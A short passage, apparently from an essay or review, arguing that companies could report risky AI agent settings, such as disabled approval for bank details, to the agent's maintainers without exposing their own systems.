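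Salomon and colleagues do not address the objection that nobody else can learn of a flaw from a private record. A company has good reason to keep an open APV secret, because an attacker could use it to learn what the company's agents can do. But the company could still tell the agent's maintainers which setting caused the problem without describing its own systems. If ten companies reported that they had left approval for bank details turned off, the maintainers would have a strong case for turning it on by default.
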